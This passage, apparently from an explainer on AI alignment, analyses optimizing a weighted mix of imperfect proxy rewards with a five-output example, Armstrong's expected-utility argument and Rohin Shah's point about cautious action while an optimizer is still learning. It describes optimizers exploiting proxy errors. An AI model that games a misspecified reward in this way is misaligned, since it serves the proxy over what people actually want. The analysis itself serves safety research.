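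In the five-output example, neither proxy is the true reward, but they make their large errors on different outputs. An unrestricted optimizer that maximizes their weighted average picks the best output, $c$, for any weight on proxy A between about 6% and 79%. Above 79%, it picks $e$, worth 0.1. If proxy B also overrated $e$ as proxy A does, no weighting would help.

The expected-utility argument is therefore mathematically correct, but relying on it requires trusting the list and its probabilities. Armstrong concedes that an optimizer given only economic output and human survival will not protect happiness, whatever weights it uses. A restriction that refers only to familiar behavior can partly protect against an omission nobody has thought of, but it gives up gains that the stated probabilities would justify.

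Both sides of this debate mostly assume that the optimizer has finished learning. Rohin Shah noted in reply to Armstrong that if the optimizer can still gather evidence about the goal, committing to the current average is almost always worse. Acting cautiously for a while can raise expected true value, even by the optimizer's own probabilities, because it keeps options open until better information arrives. That benefit disappears if the restriction also prevents the optimizer from learning, or if it stays in place after the evidence arrives.
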